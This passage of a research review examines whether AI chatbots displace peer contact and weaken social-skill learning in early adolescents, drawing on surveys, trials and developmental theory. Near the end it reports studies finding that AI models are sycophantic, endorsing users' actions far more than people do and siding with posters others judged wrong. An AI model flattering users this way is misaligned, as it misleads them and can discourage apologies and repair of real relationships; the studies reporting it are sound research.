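Of the 439 established adult users who returned, about a quarter (108) had stopped using the chatbots within a year. Some children who prefer chatbots in sixth grade will presumably have lost interest by seventh, too. But among the 331 adults who continued, the number who described their chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217, so a child who starts by making up stories with a chatbot could end up confiding in it.

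### Whether chatbots fill a gap

Some of the same researchers had tested compensation more directly in *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier one-time survey of 1,131 adult Character.AI users. Users with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to give companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, which fits selection. Those who gave this reason also had lower well-being (coefficient −0.48).

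If chatbots compensate for missing friends, having few friends should harm well-being less among people who use chatbots for companionship. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this. Their data favored a statistical model without this effect over one with it by about 6.5 to 1.

Their results for heavy use in general are harder to interpret. Heavier users had higher well-being overall, but the link between having a large social network and being happy was weaker among them. The researchers interpret this as substitution, in which chatbots weaken the benefits of human relationships. But the same interaction also means that the link between heavy use and well-being varies with network size. With heavy use and network size measured in standard deviations, the coefficient for heavy use is 0.25 for someone with an average network, 0.36 for someone one standard deviation below average, and 0.14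 for someone one standard deviation above. Heavy use was therefore most strongly associated with well-being among people with the fewest close contacts, which is roughly what one would expect if chatbots compensate for a lack of them.

Stanford's own account of the research, *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026), makes a stronger causal claim than the data allow. It describes people with limited networks as feeling lonelier "after" seeking emotional support from chatbots, but the researchers surveyed each person only once, so they couldn't compare anyone's loneliness before and after.

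The evidence of compensation is better among older people, though it is also only correlational. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older adults in Guangzhou, China, who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, and that the difference was larger among people with fewer human connections. A chatbot could displace much more human contact for a middle schooler than for a retired woman who lives alone and may have few conversations to begin with.

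Studies of young adults in China give a more mixed picture. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026) surveyed 1,200 students three times, about eight weeks apart. Students who felt more supported by chatbots were less lonely later but more anxious about social interaction. If chatbot support caused both differences, this is close to the case of the boy who feels better and stops going to the basketball court. But students who are nervous around people may just appreciate chatbots more, and feeling supported by a chatbot isn't the same as using it a lot.

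*Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults* uses reports from 843 participants, aged 18 to 29, on whether their chatbot use had reduced their offline contact. These reports helped to account statistically for the link between use and loneliness. People who cancel dinner to keep chatting probably know what the chatbot replaced, but it is much harder for them to know which invitations never came because they had stopped inviting others, or which evenings would have been empty anyway. A lonely person may also blame the chatbot for a social life that was already shrinking.

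### What trials can and can't show

Trials deal with selection by randomly assigning who uses a chatbot. They can still fail to detect chatbots replacing time with peers if both groups use one, or if the comparison group does something equally solitary.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reports the largest of these trials. The researchers asked 981 adults, with an average age of 40, to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Loneliness and socializing both fell slightly, but without a group that used no chatbot, the researchers couldn't rule out explanations such as holidays or the season.

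The trial could have shown whether intimate conversations reduce contact with people more than impersonal ones do. The first version of the paper reported several differences between the assigned groups, including slightly more loneliness among people who had personal conversations. But *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the revised version, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. With about five minutes of use a day, the kind of conversation doesn't seem to have mattered much.

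People who used ChatGPT for longer ended up lonelier and socialized less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. In the first version, the coefficients for daily use were 0.03 for loneliness, on a scale of 1 to 4, and −0.05 for socializing, on a scale of 0 to 5. Average daily use ranged from one minute to nearly 28. But participants chose how long to talk, so this part of the study has the same weakness as a survey. Someone who quarreled with a friend in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more and gone out less, and adjusting for how she felt in the first week wouldn't account for that. Fang warned against concluding that more use necessarily does harm, according to the MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*.

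Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

This counts against the idea that a companion chatbot quickly damages an adult's social life, but people also play word games alone. If ten minutes of any solitary activity replaces a call to a friend, both groups would have missed that call, and the trial would have found no difference. The trial tests whether chatbots are worse than what they replace in the addition scenario. It was also fairly small, with about 90 people in each group. At that size, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of around 0.4 standard deviations or more,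 although adjusting for initial scores would help detect smaller ones.

Guingrich and Graziano found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. One of their measures counted both helpful and harmful impacts, so a greater impact isn't necessarily a worse one. The findings also depend on participants' own judgments of how the chatbot had affected their relationships.

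A trial at the University of British Columbia (UBC) is the most relevant to Prinstein's argument because it compared a chatbot with a peer. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025), a thesis that became a 2026 journal article with Folk, Dunn and others, describes the trial of 296 students in their first semester of university. Every day for two weeks, some students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a peer and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Li had expected the chatbot to do about as well as the stranger, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

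The trial shows what a student might lose if a chatbot took a peer's place, but not how often this happens, because the researchers decided who talked to whom. It also gives some evidence against rapid harm, since students who texted Sam ended up no lonelier than those who kept a journal.

Contact after the two weeks may matter more for displacement. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that about a third of the students in the peer group exchanged contact information to stay in touch, while very few in the chatbot group kept talking to Sam. One conversation with a peer can lead to others, and to meeting the peer's friends. If a chatbot replaces that first conversation, a child may lose much more time with peers than she spent with the chatbot. This could be especially important at the start of middle school, when many children have to make new friends,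 as university students do in their first semester.

The result may not fully apply to twelve-year-olds. The paired students met briefly in person before they began texting, an introduction the chatbot group didn't have, and most participants weren't very lonely to begin with. The researchers had also asked them to send at least one meaningful message a day. A child assigned a random classmate might get less thoughtful messages, or unkind ones.

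Chatbots can also increase contact with people. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn in which participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who prepared for it with AI were more likely to have it than those who used AI for something unrelated. Working out an apology with a chatbot could likewise lead a girl to talk to a friend.

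### Evidence from adolescents

These studies included only adults and university students, not middle schoolers. A twelve-year-old usually has to go to school, so avoiding people is harder than it is for an adult. But adults who withdraw have often already had decades of friendship, which a twelve-year-old hasn't. Chatbots might therefore replace time with peers less often in early adolescence, but cause more harm when they do.

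No published study yet appears to follow children under 18 over time and measure both their use of chatbots for companionship and their contact with peers. The main published evidence comes from Herbener and Damholdt's survey of 1,599 Danish high school students at 15 schools. Dolan (2025), in *Do chatbots fill a social void?*, reports that 234 of the students (14.6%) said they had had a friend-like conversation with a chatbot in the past month. When the researchers read the students' descriptions, they found that most of these conversations were practical, and only 39 students (2.4%) had used chatbots for social conversation or emotional support.

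Those 39 students were significantly lonelier than their schoolmates and felt less supported. In a simple comparison with a group that small, a difference must be at least about 0.3 standard deviations to be significant, so the gap was probably not trivial. The students were also more likely to start these conversations when they were lonely, in a bad mood or needed someone to confide in. This suggests that the bad feeling often came first, as in selection and compensation. *I am here for you* (2025) reports that warm chatbots appeal especially to vulnerable adolescents, which is another reason to expect selection.

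Chatbots could still displace peers even when a bad mood comes first. A lonely boy who opens a chatbot on a Saturday might otherwise have messaged a classmate. Herbener and Damholdt surveyed the students only once, so they couldn't tell whether such choices made anyone lonelier over time. Students interested in chatbots may also have been more likely to take part, which would make even 2.4% too high for Danish students at the time. Use has probably grown since then.

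In a 2026 article in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health*, Ha and colleagues use the term "relational displacement" for adolescents substituting AI for conversations with other people, according to Arizona State University's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows*. They are concerned partly about which conversations disappear. A teenager who asks a chatbot to confirm that she was right in an argument with her boyfriend may put off the harder conversation with him, even if she sees him as often as before.

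Some of the teenagers who advised the researchers also gave the example of using AI for homework help instead of asking classmates. Children can do this without using chatbots for companionship or preferring them to peers in general. A boy who much prefers his classmates' company might still ask ChatGPT about fractions because it answers faster, and lose a small reason to call one of them. If homework calls help children make friends, chatbots could reduce peer contact among children who aren't included in Prinstein's classroom figure.

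Ha and colleagues offer these examples as illustrations, which can show that displacement is possible but not how common it is. A teenager who says AI is replacing human connection may be describing her own life, her friends' lives or something she has read.

Maheux told NPR that the link between chatbot use and mental health may run in both directions, which fits Folk and Dunn's results for adults. But chatbots could worsen children's moods without reducing the time they spend with friends. Kayla Anderson of the Jed Foundation was more cautious, telling NPR that the direction was unclear from the foundation's own data.

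There is stronger evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots than that chatbots take them away from others. For the typical young user, chatbots can't displace much time with peers, since phone records show median use of seconds a day. Displacement is much more plausible for the few who spend an hour or more a day with chatbots, but no published study shows how many of them would otherwise have been with peers. The earlier assumption that half of the children who prefer chatbots see less of their peers as a result is still a guess, and it looks more likely to be too high than too low, at least for time. The effect on the depth of peer relationships is more uncertain, because a child needs only a few minutes to tell a chatbot something she would once have told a friend.

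### What would show displacement in middle schoolers

A fall in the time children spend together wouldn't be enough to show that chatbots replace time with peers, because conversation was already declining for other reasons before chatbots became popular. Pfeifer and Mehl analyzed audio recordings from more than 2,000 people aged 10 to 94, according to the Association for Psychological Science. They found that the average number of words people spoke a day fell by 338 each year from 2005 to 2019, a total drop of about 28%. ChatGPT wasn't released until 2022. If children in 2026 talk to each other less than children did in 2016, chatbots may have added to the existing trend or had nothing to do with it.

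Researchers would learn more by measuring peer time in the same children repeatedly. They could ask sixth graders every month how many hours they spent with friends outside school, messaging friends, using chatbots for companionship, and alone with television or games. They would also need to ask whom the children had told about any worries, because children could spend as much time with friends as before but confide in them less. Including summer vacation would be useful because school doesn't bring the children together then.

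The simplest analysis would compare changes in each child's chatbot time with changes in their peer time. If peer time falls by an hour for every extra hour with a chatbot, the slope is −1, and the chatbot appears to be replacing peers completely. A slope of −0.25 would mean 15 minutes of peer time lost per extra chatbot hour. A slope of zero would suggest that children are adding chatbot time without giving up peer time, especially if time spent on television and games fell instead.

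A negative slope could still have another cause. A girl whose best friend moves away might lose five hours a week with that friend and spend two of those hours with a chatbot. The slope would be −2.5, even though the chatbot didn't cause any of the lost time. An hour with a chatbot can't directly replace more than an hour with friends, so a slope steeper than −1 would suggest that something else was reducing peer contact, or that lost conversations were leading to lost friendships. Monthly surveys could help distinguish these explanations by showing whether time with friends or time with the chatbot changed first.

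Arizona State University reports that Ha is leading an 18-month study that will use phone data to follow 300 adolescents and their romantic partners. The study should show much more clearly how adolescents' AI use and relationships change together. But it may include few children like the ones Prinstein described, because adolescents with romantic partners are mostly older than middle schoolers and all have at least one close relationship with another young person.

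A trial that limited companionship use would give stronger evidence. Researchers could recruit middle schoolers who already use chatbots for companionship, ask a randomly chosen half of their families to restrict that use for eight weeks, and compare how much time the two groups spend with peers. Both groups could still use chatbots for homework, so the trial would test companionship use rather than access to AI in general.

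Such a trial would have to be large. If children's weekly time with friends has a standard deviation of five hours, detecting a difference of one hour would take about 400 children per group. If 12% of middle schoolers use chatbots for companionship, researchers would have to screen nearly 7,000 children to find 800 who do, and more if some families refused to take part. The trial would need fewer children if researchers also measured peer time beforehand, and more if some children secretly kept using chatbots.

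The researchers would also have to be careful about taking a chatbot away from a child who has nobody else to talk to, and would probably need to offer those children other support. That would make the result harder to interpret, since support such as a weekly meeting with a counselor could itself help a child make friends.

Removing a chatbot may not reverse its effects, either. If a girl's friends stopped inviting her in the spring because she never came, eight weeks without a chatbot in the fall may not bring the invitations back. A trial could then find no effect even if the chatbot was why she stopped going.

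## How peers teach social skills

Prinstein's argument depends on a third premise, that early adolescents learn social skills through contact with peers. This could mean that peers teach things nobody else can, or only that they are one kind of teacher among several. The weaker claim is easier to defend, but it supports the argument less, because a child who sees less of her peers could learn much the same from her parents, siblings or a good drama teacher.

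### Why equals have to negotiate

The classic case for the strong form comes from the Swiss psychologist Piaget, who distinguished two kinds of relationship in *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932). In the first, which he called constraint, a child looks up to someone who doesn't look up to her, and she thinks a rule is right because that person gave it. In the second, cooperation, two people respect each other and have to agree on what is fair. If two eleven-year-olds argue about the front seat of the car, a father can end the argument by saying who sits there. On their own, unless one of them is willing to use force, they have to find an arrangement both will accept, so each has to work out what the other thinks is fair.

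Piaget thought that young children can't separate their own point of view from other people's, and that they learn to do so only by cooperating. He thought that children feel a faint sense of fairness whenever they quarrel and make up, and that this sense depends on "a long reciprocal education of the children by each other".

His evidence came largely from asking children about rules, lies and punishments. Until 7 or 8, they mostly treated whatever an adult ordered as just. From about 8 to 11 they put equality first, and from 11 or 12 they began to allow for circumstances, such as by making things easier for younger children. Children of 6 and 7 called hitting back naughty, though they did it all the time, while 10-year-olds thought it was fair.

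The last of these changes comes at about the start of middle school, which fits Prinstein's argument. But twelve-year-olds also reason better than eight-year-olds, and interviews at different ages can't separate the effect of better reasoning from that of four more years of quarrels.

Piaget also had a low opinion of parents, and compared the average parent to an unintelligent government that keeps adding laws. But he said that an adult who practices reciprocity with a child has an enormous influence, and many parents now negotiate over bedtimes and phones. So by his theory parents can teach cooperation too, though unlike a peer, a parent can stop negotiating at any point and decide.

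Another difference, according to Laursen and Hafen (2009) in *Future Directions in the Study of Close Relationships*, is that conflict can end a friendship but is less of a threat to a family relationship, which neither side chose. A girl who screams at her mother will still have a mother the next day, but if she screams at a friend, she may have to repair the friendship or lose it, and the friend is under no obligation to help.

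In *The interpersonal theory of psychiatry*, the American psychiatrist Harry Stack Sullivan (1953) focused on one close friend rather than equals in general. He held that in preadolescence, the years just before puberty, a child comes to care about a close friend's needs almost as much as her own. Before then, she may take turns because it is the rule or because she wants a turn herself. Now she starts to think about what would make her friend happy. Sullivan was known for treating people with schizophrenia, so his account is better read as a clinician's theory than as a finding about ordinary schoolchildren.

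The two theories have different implications for a child who prefers chatbots. School provides plenty of what Piaget described, because she has to share equipment, argue about teams and divide up group projects even if she spends her evenings with a chatbot. But school doesn't guarantee the friendship Sullivan described. If Sullivan was right, she could spend six hours a day among peers and still miss the most important lesson, especially if she confides in a chatbot when confiding in a classmate would have made them close friends.

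### An empty seat that wasn't saved

Neither theory explains in much detail how an encounter with a peer changes what a child does next time. Crick and Dodge (1994) set out the standard model of this in *A review and reformulation of social information-processing mechanisms in children's social adjustment*. It breaks a social encounter into mental steps, each of which can go well or badly.

Suppose twelve-year-old Hannah walks into the cafeteria and finds that Zoe, the friend she usually eats with, is at a full table and hasn't saved her a seat.

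Hannah first has to notice what is going on, and what she notices affects everything that follows. Far more is happening than she can take in. She might see Zoe laughing with the girl next to her, or she might instead see that Zoe has a bag on her lap, as if she had been saving a place and lost it.

Then she interprets it. Zoe may have dropped her, forgotten her or been unable to stop someone from sitting down. In *Children's Defensive Mindset*, Dodge (2024) describes how much this step matters. For his doctoral research, he asked boys aged 7 to 12 to imagine a peer doing something ambiguous, such as spilling milk on their laps. Boys who thought the peer had meant it said they would retaliate 60% of the time, compared with 26% when they thought it was an accident. Later studies found the same pattern across ages and in both sexes.

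Her interpretation leads to an emotion, and the emotion leads to a goal. If she is hurt, she may want to get even, to avoid looking stupid in front of the cafeteria, or to keep Zoe as a friend. Dodge cites research by Rose and Asher in which the children who consistently sought revenge, even on friends, had the most trouble with peers.

With a goal in mind, Hannah thinks of things she could do. She could squeeze in with a joke, eat somewhere else and ask Zoe about it later, or ignore her all afternoon. To choose, she has to guess what each would lead to and how much she would like the result. Fontaine and Dodge expressed this as a formula, which in simplified form is

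V = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

where V is how good a response seems, each p is how likely the child thinks an outcome is, and each v is how much she would value it. Dodge says that children don't do this consciously and may not literally do it at all.

Suppose Hannah thinks that ignoring Zoe has a 60% chance of producing an apology, which Hannah values at 10, and a 40% chance of annoying Zoe, which she values at −5. Ignoring Zoe then has an expected value of 4. She thinks that asking Zoe what happened is equally likely to lead to a friendly explanation, which she values at 8, or an embarrassing silence, which she values at −4, so asking has an expected value of 2. Hannah ignores Zoe because that option has the higher expected value.

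Zoe doesn't apologize. She hardly notices that Hannah is ignoring her until last period, and the next day she sits with someone else because she assumes Hannah is angry with her. Hannah now puts the chance of an apology at 30%. Ignoring Zoe scores −0.5 on the new estimate, so Hannah asks instead the next time something like this happens.

Carrying out the choice also takes skill. Hannah could get much the same information by asking "Was the table full?" or "Why didn't you save me a seat?", but the second sounds like an accusation. If Zoe gets defensive, Hannah can learn that her tone was wrong even though asking was a good idea. If Zoe says an eighth grader took the seat, Hannah learns that she misread what happened, and next time she may look for the bag.

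A real peer is hard to replace here. Only Zoe knows why she didn't save the seat, and only she can be annoyed, explain herself or move over the next day. Hannah's mother could suggest that the table was probably full, and she might well be right, but she would be guessing. Zoe's reactions are informative partly because she has interests of her own and isn't trying to teach Hannah anything.

The same process can teach a child the wrong thing. If Hannah decides that Zoe did it on purpose and snaps at her, Zoe may snap back, and Hannah will take that as proof. Dodge calls the expectation of hostility self-reinforcing. He found that most children who expect it everywhere had experienced physical abuse, harsh parenting or long-term rejection by peers. So children learn useful skills from contact with peers only if the peers respond reasonably well.

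The evidence is strong for the model's account of how children react, but weaker for its account of how they learn. In one of Dodge's experiments, each boy was working on a puzzle for a prize when he heard a recording of what he thought was another boy in the next room knocking the puzzle over. When the recording made clear that the damage was accidental, none of the boys retaliated against the other boy's puzzle. When the intent was unclear, 20% of habitually aggressive boys did, compared with 7% of the others. This shows that a boy's reading of a peer's intentions affects what he does, but it doesn't show that he learned to read intentions from peers.

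### Whether practice builds skill

Children get better at handling conflict with age, as we would expect if they learn by having conflicts. *The dimensionality of the Conflict Resolution Styles Inventory across age and relationships* summarizes a 2001 meta-analysis by Laursen and colleagues, which statistically combined earlier studies of how peers settle disputes. Coercion, such as threats and insults, became less common with age. By late adolescence, young people relied more on negotiation and on disengagement, which means dropping the matter or walking away. Middle schoolers are partway through this change, so they presumably still have a good deal to learn.

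But the meta-analysis compares ages, as Piaget did, so it has the same weakness. Negotiating requires a child to hold two points of view in mind, and a sixteen-year-old might do that better than a ten-year-old even without much practice. Coercion between parents and children also declines over these years. Children may be using at home what they learned from friends, or the reverse. Or their reasoning may mature, which would help them get along with both parents and friends.

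Comparing children of the same age gets around this problem. Laursen and Hafen describe an experiment in which preteens who had constructive conflicts with friends solved problems better, particularly difficult ones. They also review a study by Adams and Laursen of adolescents' grades, withdrawal and delinquency. In good relationships, adolescents with an average amount of conflict did at least as well as those with none, but those with more than the average did worse. In poor relationships, every increase in conflict was associated with worse results. This is roughly what we would expect if arguing with a friend is useful practice and arguing with someone who dislikes you isn't. However, none of these outcomes is quite a social skill, and teenagers who are doing well may simply have better friends.

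*Five days at outdoor education camp without screens improves preteen skills* (Uhls, Michikyan and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known attempt to measure the effect of more face-to-face contact. Its subjects were 51 sixth graders from a public school in Southern California who spent five days at a camp without phones, computers or television, living in cabins, hiking and building emergency shelters together. The comparison group was 54 sixth graders from the next year's class at the same school, who had an ordinary week of lessons. Both groups normally spent about four and a half hours a day outside school texting, watching television and playing video games.

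On Monday and again on Friday, the children looked at 48 photographs of faces for two seconds each and wrote down the emotion. They also watched short scenes with the words removed and described what the characters were feeling.

| | Camp, Monday | Camp, Friday | School, Monday | School, Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on 48 faces | 14.02 | 9.41 | 12.24 | 9.81 |
| Score on scenes without words | 26% | 31% | 28% | 28% |

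The camp group improved more on both tests, with effect sizes of 0.33 standard deviations for the faces and 0.66 for the scenes, which would be impressive for five days. The children at school also improved on the faces test, which Uhls and colleagues attributed to having taken it before.

The researchers didn't assign children to the groups at random. Selection bias may not be a serious problem, because the school sent its whole sixth grade to the camp and planned to send the comparison group the following spring. But the two groups' weeks differed in almost every way. Uhls and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of being in a group, in nature and without screens, though they think face-to-face time mattered most. All the campers also shared the same week, so a particularly good counselor or a bad quarrel in one cabin could have affected many of them.

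The difference in starting scores is also a problem. The campers took their first test right after getting off the bus and made nearly two more errors on the faces test than the other group. If the trip had left them tired or overexcited, they would probably have improved by Friday wherever they had spent the week. Christian Jarrett, in the World Economic Forum's *How to improve children's interpersonal skills* (2015), objected that the campers had merely caught up with the children at school. His objection is fair for the faces test, where the groups finished less than half an error apart, but on the scenes test the campers started two points behind and finished three points ahead. Jarrett also noted that the paper doesn't say whether the people giving the tests knew which group each child was in.

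Even if the effect is real, we don't know whether it lasted, because nobody tested the children again. Reading a face is also only the first step in dealing with someone. Hannah could see that Zoe was embarrassed and still not know what to say to her.

The comparison children also spent the week among classmates, but their scores on the scenes didn't change. If the camp's advantage came from time with peers, it came from contact beyond what school already provides. That would bear directly on Prinstein's argument, because this is the contact a chatbot could displace. However, I would not put much weight on two tests and one week of camp.

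### What happened as screens spread

If less face-to-face time weakened children's social skills, those skills should have declined somewhat after tablets and smartphones arrived. In *Kids These Days*, Downey and Gibbs (2020) looked for a decline using two large US surveys that followed children from kindergarten to fifth grade. The first included 19,150 children who started kindergarten in 1998, and the second included 13,400 who started in 2010. Teachers rated each child six times on interpersonal skills, such as making and keeping friends, and on self-control, such as managing temper.

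Downey and Gibbs found no decline in social skills. According to the Ohio State University release *Tech not hurting social skills of 'kids these days' (2020)*, teachers tended to rate the later group slightly higher, and parents' ratings gave similar results. Within each group, social skills developed much the same way in children who spent a lot of time on screens as in those who spent little. The exception was children who went on gaming or social networking sites many times a day, whose social skills were slightly lower.

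Teachers' ratings may, however, miss a decline that affects everyone. Teachers in these surveys chose from a scale from "never" to "very often", and what they count as "often" may depend on the rest of the class. If every child became a little worse at settling arguments, a teacher who compared them with one another would give the same ratings as before.

Elder and Zhou (2017), in *The Black-White Gap in Non-Cognitive Skills Among Elementary School Children*, found signs that teachers do this. Using the same two surveys, they compared how much children differed between schools with how much they differed within them. Relative to differences within schools, differences between schools were nearly four times as large for third-grade math scores as for teachers' ratings of attentiveness and persistence. They concluded that teachers were partly rating children against their schoolmates. Schools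 may also differ less in children's persistence than in their math, in which case the ratings are more accurate than this result suggests.

If teachers rate children against their classmates, their ratings could hide a decline in social skills between 1998 and 2010. This can't so easily explain why heavy and light screen users looked alike, because a teacher comparing classmates should notice if the heavy users get along worse with the others. The comparison within each group is therefore more persuasive than the one between 1998 and 2010, although it isn't an experiment, and parents who limit screens may differ in other ways.

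The bigger limitation is that Downey and Gibbs studied screen use rather than the loss of time with peers. If tablets mostly replaced television, children had no less practice with each other, so there was no reason to expect their skills to decline. The children were also only about 11 at the last rating, and the later group finished fifth grade years before ChatGPT appeared. The study is a good reason to distrust confident claims that technology has ruined children's social skills, but it provides much less evidence about seventh graders who have stopped calling their friends.

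### Parents, siblings, teachers and programs

Children also learn a good deal about people from non-peers, including siblings early in life. Uhls and colleagues cite research by Dunn and others in which children who cooperated with a sibling in their third year were better at naming emotions in their fourth. Older siblings can usually win arguments because they are bigger, but they are closer to equals than parents are.

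Parents can provide some of the same practice as friends. Laursen and Hafen report that adolescents who have constructive disagreements with their parents tend to be better at seeing other people's points of view. They also cite Kruger, who found that conflict with peers was associated with more cognitive development than conflict with parents, largely because peers more often had to explain and justify themselves. A parent who asks a child to make a case, and sometimes gives in, may therefore provide much of what Piaget thought only equals could.

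Home also affects how children interpret their peers' behavior. Dodge describes a study in which 1,299 eight-year-olds from 12 cultural groups judged what a peer had intended in ambiguous situations. Children in Jinan, China, assumed hostility 17% of the time, and children in Zarqa, Jordan, 54%. What adults teach probably explains part of a difference this large, although children in each place also learn from peers who share the same assumptions.

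Teachers also affect social skills, at least in younger children. In *Teacher Effects on Social/Behavioral Skills in Early Elementary School*, Jennings and DiPrete estimated that having an above-average rather than a below-average kindergarten teacher raised children's social and behavioral skills by about 0.19 standard deviations.

Attempts to teach social skills deliberately have had mixed results. As a graduate student, Dodge used video to show aggressive, unpopular twelve-year-old boys what other children saw during real encounters. In a randomized trial, this had no effect on their behavior by the end of the school year. He later concluded that he had trained the wrong skill, because the boys could already spot hostility but had trouble believing that anyone meant well. Fast Track, a much broader program that began when aggressive children were six, improved their behavior in a randomized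 trial. The EPPI-Centre's *Conflict resolution and peer mediation*, a systematic review of school programs, also found some benefits from teaching students to negotiate and to mediate each other's disputes.

No study separates the social skills children learn from peers from those they learn from adults, and it may not be possible to separate them. Hannah's mother can tell her to ask before assuming the worst, but Hannah still has to try it on Zoe. Good advice may keep a child from repeating the same mistake for years, but she may never find out whether it works if she has nobody to try it on. Losing time with peers could therefore make advice from parents and teachers less useful, even if most of the ideas come from adults.

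The strong form of the third premise therefore goes too far, but peers are probably the hardest people to replace for practicing social skills. How much practice a child needs is less clear. Laursen and Hafen propose that the benefits of conflict rise steeply at first and then level off. If time with peers works the same way, a boy who argues with his friends every day at lunch and at soccer would lose little by spending an hour with a chatbot in the evening, but a girl could lose most of her practice if the chatbot took the one hour when she has a real conversation with someone her own age.

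## What talking to a chatbot teaches

A girl who spends that hour with a chatbot instead of a friend may still learn something from the conversation. The fourth premise of Prinstein's argument is that she learns much less than she would have from a peer.

Nagata, Memon and colleagues make the clinical case for this in *Adolescent Health and Generative AI*, a January 2026 viewpoint in *JAMA Pediatrics*. They argue that AI typically affirms what users think, which deprives adolescents of chances to work through disagreements. They add that relationships with AI often involve no negotiation or sacrifice, and that AI can't be physically present. But they acknowledge that there is little to no empirical evidence on how generative AI affects adolescents' health. They also list possible benefits, such as less loneliness, or more time for social learning if AI takes over tedious work. Their concerns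 are reasonable hypotheses, but some, such as the tendency to affirm users, describe how companies currently build chatbots and could change, while others, such as the lack of physical presence, would apply to any chatbot.

### What a chatbot lacks

| What a peer brings | What a chatbot offers | Why the chatbot falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Needs of her own | It can play a character who wants something | By nature |
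| Disagreement | It usually agrees, but can argue | By design |
| A risk of rejection | It can end a conversation, but not a place in a group of friends | Mostly by nature |
| A history shared with others | It may remember what the child has told it | Memory is a design choice, but absence from school life isn't |
| Nonverbal cues | Some have a voice or an animated face | Mostly by design |

Whether a chatbot disagrees with its user is the clearest example of a design choice. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, made agreeable, neutral and challenging chatbots from the same OpenAI model, mostly by changing its instructions. The model tended to agree so much that they had to add a second step to remove leftover validation from the neutral chatbot's replies.

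Nick Allen, a clinical psychologist at the University of Oregon, also treats a chatbot's personality as a design choice. In the Center for the Developing Adolescent's *Adolescence, AI, and the Future of Authentic Human Connection*, a March 2026 panel discussion, he joked that chatbots tell him he has an endless supply of great ideas, which he found enjoyable and compelling but very different from a human relationship. Allen had asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, what the company's published principles for it meant for adolescents. Claude replied that they offered some protection against dependency and manipulation but didn't engage with research on adolescent development. Allen suspects that nobody at the leading AI companies is thinking explicitly about what young people need. He may be right, but a chatbot's summary of one document isn't much evidence.

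Companies may have little reason to make chatbots more challenging. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 adults try all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

A chatbot's lack of needs is harder to fix. In *Lilo*, Elbaum, Malik and colleagues (2026) built a simulated group chat in which a boy called Sagi refuses to invite his friend Reut to his "boys only" birthday party. A child can practice looking for a compromise, but no real girl misses a party if she fails. She may still practice being considerate, particularly if she half believes Reut is real. But she can't find out whether she has made Reut happy, which is the kind of thing Sullivan thought children learned from a close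 friend.

Much of a chatbot's appeal seems to come from the lack of risk. Alison Lee, who studies how young people use AI and was on the same panel as Allen, said young people told her that AI doesn't judge them and that talking to it has no consequences. She contrasted this with the experience of a high school student who had argued with a friend. The group chat went silent because her friends had started another one without her, and she then saw a picture of them together with the caption "real ones only". A programmer could make a chatbot refuse to talk to her, but that would be nothing like losing her friends in public, and it would remove the reason many children use chatbots.

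Memory gives a chatbot only a limited shared history with a child. Even if it remembers every quarrel she describes, it has only her side and no memories in common with her classmates. A company could add it to the class group chat, which would give it more information, but it would still miss what happens in person, such as in the cafeteria.

The lack of nonverbal cues is a weaker objection. Text removes tone and facial expressions, but Elbaum and colleagues point out that this is also true of messages between children. Voice chatbots restore some tone, and an animated face could provide expressions to read. Practice with an animated face is less certain to help children read real ones. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*, Koegel, Ponder and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which adolescents matched emotional situations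 to cartoon faces. The adolescents improved on tests that used cartoons and stories, but not on one that used photographs of faces.

Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, emphasizes how quickly people respond to each other. She has filmed teenage couples talking about jealousy. A girl might tell her boyfriend not to talk to a certain other girl, and he might give in, object or ask what she means. Ha told the panel that teenagers develop a range of ways to respond by practicing many such "micro-responses". She thinks that outsourcing some of this to AI interferes with what adolescents need to learn about relationships.

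Ha's recordings are good evidence of how teenagers practice with each other, but she is inferring that AI interferes with that practice. The couples were also probably older than most middle schoolers. Ha also said AI could be a lifesaver for some young people, and that researchers need to find out whom it helps and in what circumstances.

### Whether agreeable chatbots make people less willing to apologize

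An agreeable chatbot might harm a child's social skills if it convinces her that she has nothing to apologize for. The main evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which reported two experiments with 1,604 people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a third experiment when they published the work in *Science* the following March, bringing the total to 2,405 people.

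They first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit advice forum in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

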